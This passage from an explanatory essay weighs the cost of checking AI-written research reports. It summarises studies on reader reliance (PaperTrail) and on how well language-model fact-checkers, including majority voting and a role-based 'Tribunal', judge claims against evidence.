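Suppose each wrong claim also takes 45 minutes to fix. If an analyst could write the whole report in 30 hours without AI, then checking and fixing the AI report takes less time only if it has fewer than 14 wrong claims. With 20 wrong claims, as in the Kosmos sample, checking and fixing would take 34.5 hours, which is longer than writing the report without AI.

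If the claims aren't labelled and the checker has to spend five minutes on each one working out what kind it is, checking takes almost 28 hours, and three wrong claims are enough to make it the slower option.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI report, because analysts also make mistakes and somebody should check their work. A buyer can also save time by checking only a sample, if they can accept the errors that remain. But checking some claims means redoing the work. The only real way to check a claim that no trial has tested the tablet in people over 80, for example, is to search for such a trial.

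Checking that references exist takes much less work by comparison. The draft of the Australian report had at least 138 footnotes. At ten minutes each, looking up 138 would have taken 23 hours, which is very little for an A$440,000 contract.

### Whether readers act on what they see

All of this assumes that people who can see a problem will act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 26 researchers and engineers from NASA.

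Their interface splits an AI answer into claims and matches them with claims from the source papers. Readers can click a claim to see its evidence. Red cards show relevant source claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how many it included. The comparison interface was more like a commercial product, where clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the source text.

Each participant used both interfaces, one for each of two tasks, in random order. Both tasks involved four papers about missions to Mars and an AI-written draft of about 300 words. Participants had to improve a synthesis of the four papers in one task and a defence of one paper against likely criticism in the other.

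To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 other words and a participant replaces 40 of them, reliance is 0.73. A participant who changes nothing scores 1.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
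| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

With PaperTrail, participants trusted the model less but kept just as much of the model's text, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues call a trust-behaviour gap. Over half of the participants mentioned lack of time. They were supposed to spend around 20 minutes on each task, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. One wrote that they had relied on the AI more because of the time limit. An employee with a report due to a client by five o'clock is probably in a similar position.

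The result doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors, because the researchers counted edits rather than corrected mistakes. Someone who checked a draft carefully, found it accurate and left it alone would score 1, the same as someone who never read it. Adding the word "not" could fix the worst error in a draft but would barely change the score. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on reliance. The researchers excluded another 12 people who finished the study, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the system.

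PaperTrail did seem to weaken the link between how much participants trusted the model and how much of its text they kept. The correlation was 0.57 with ordinary source links and 0.06 with PaperTrail. Perhaps some people using PaperTrail based their edits on what they found rather than on their trust in the model, but the researchers can't tell from these data.

Other studies suggest that the type of help matters. Kim and colleagues, as cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and retrieved passages were safer. DeVerna and colleagues found in the same year that fact checks written by a language model didn't make people better at judging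 headlines.

These results favour showing readers the passage itself over an AI-written account of why it supports the claim. That works for quotations and summaries, but no passage contains the conclusion of an inference, so readers need some account of the reasoning, which could mislead them if it is well written and wrong. Professional fact-checkers told Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein in 2025 that they wanted automated explanations to include the evidence behind a verdict, a way to replicate it, and a statement of what was uncertain or missing. A list of bridging premises would provide some of this.

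### What automated checkers can take over

Software could do some of the checking when people lack the time. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (November 2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested how well language models judge claims when given the evidence. They used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, the models received a set of passages, usually eight, that mixed the fact-checkers' own evidence with passages written for other claims. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

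The researchers compared several ways of using more computing power. They tried larger models, and they also ran a small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. They also built a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim. Code checks that the quotations are genuine, and another role, the auditor, then judges what each one shows without knowing which side proposed it. If no quotation survives, the Tribunal gives no verdict.

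The small model, with 9 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 186 claims. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on only 156, mainly because it labeled the evidence insufficient much more often. The majority vote was right on 196. The Tribunal made up of small models was right on 164, or on 195 when the small model's own verdict was used wherever the Tribunal gave none.

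To save time, someone could accept every verdict the software gives and check only the claims it leaves undecided. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows how many wrong verdicts they would accept and how many claims they would still have to check.

| Checker | Right verdicts | Claims decided | Wrong among those decided | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 186 | 203 | 50 | 97 |
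| Larger model | 156 | 146 | 28 | 154 |
| Small model, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 49 | 88 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 166 | 36 | 134 |

A careful user might prefer the larger model, despite its worse result in the first column, because it would pass on 28 mistakes instead of 50. The user would have to check 57 more claims by hand, and about one in five of the model's decisions would still be wrong, which is too many for anyone who has to sign the report.

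The researchers also removed the real evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The models should then have declined to decide, but they still decided on 7% to 14% of the claims. One claim was that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal of small models quoted this as proof that the claim came from a prank website and ruled the claim refuted. The code accepted the quotation because it was genuine.

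Asking a second model may help less than one would hope. The larger model and a model from another developer were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. If two checkers make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Pavlíček and colleagues used compressed open models with their reasoning switched off, and developed the instructions on the small one. The best commercial models would probably do better. But the task was easier in one respect than checking a research report, because the evidence was short answers written by fact-checkers, not whole papers. The researchers scored only the verdicts, and they point out that a correct verdict can be based on a quotation that doesn't justify it, so the share of sound arguments may be lower than the share of correct verdicts.

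Software is more reliable for checks that have a definite answer. A program can look up a reference in a catalogue, search a page for a quotation, compare a figure with its source, redo a sum and rerun code. A catalogue search would have flagged Crawford's books before anyone paid for them. A program can also use a search log to list every source the report never mentions, but a person has to decide which omissions matter.

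For inferences, software may be more useful if it reports what a claim depends on instead of giving a verdict. In one case from the study, the claim said that two named men threw bacon at a mosque and went to prison for eight months. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". The larger model rated the evidence insufficient because the names were missing, while the small model accepted the claim and described the missing names as "a minor gap". Both models identified the same bridging premise, that the pair were these two men, but only the small model accepted it. A person who saw only "supported" or "insufficient" wouldn't know that the verdict depended on two names, which they could look up in a minute.
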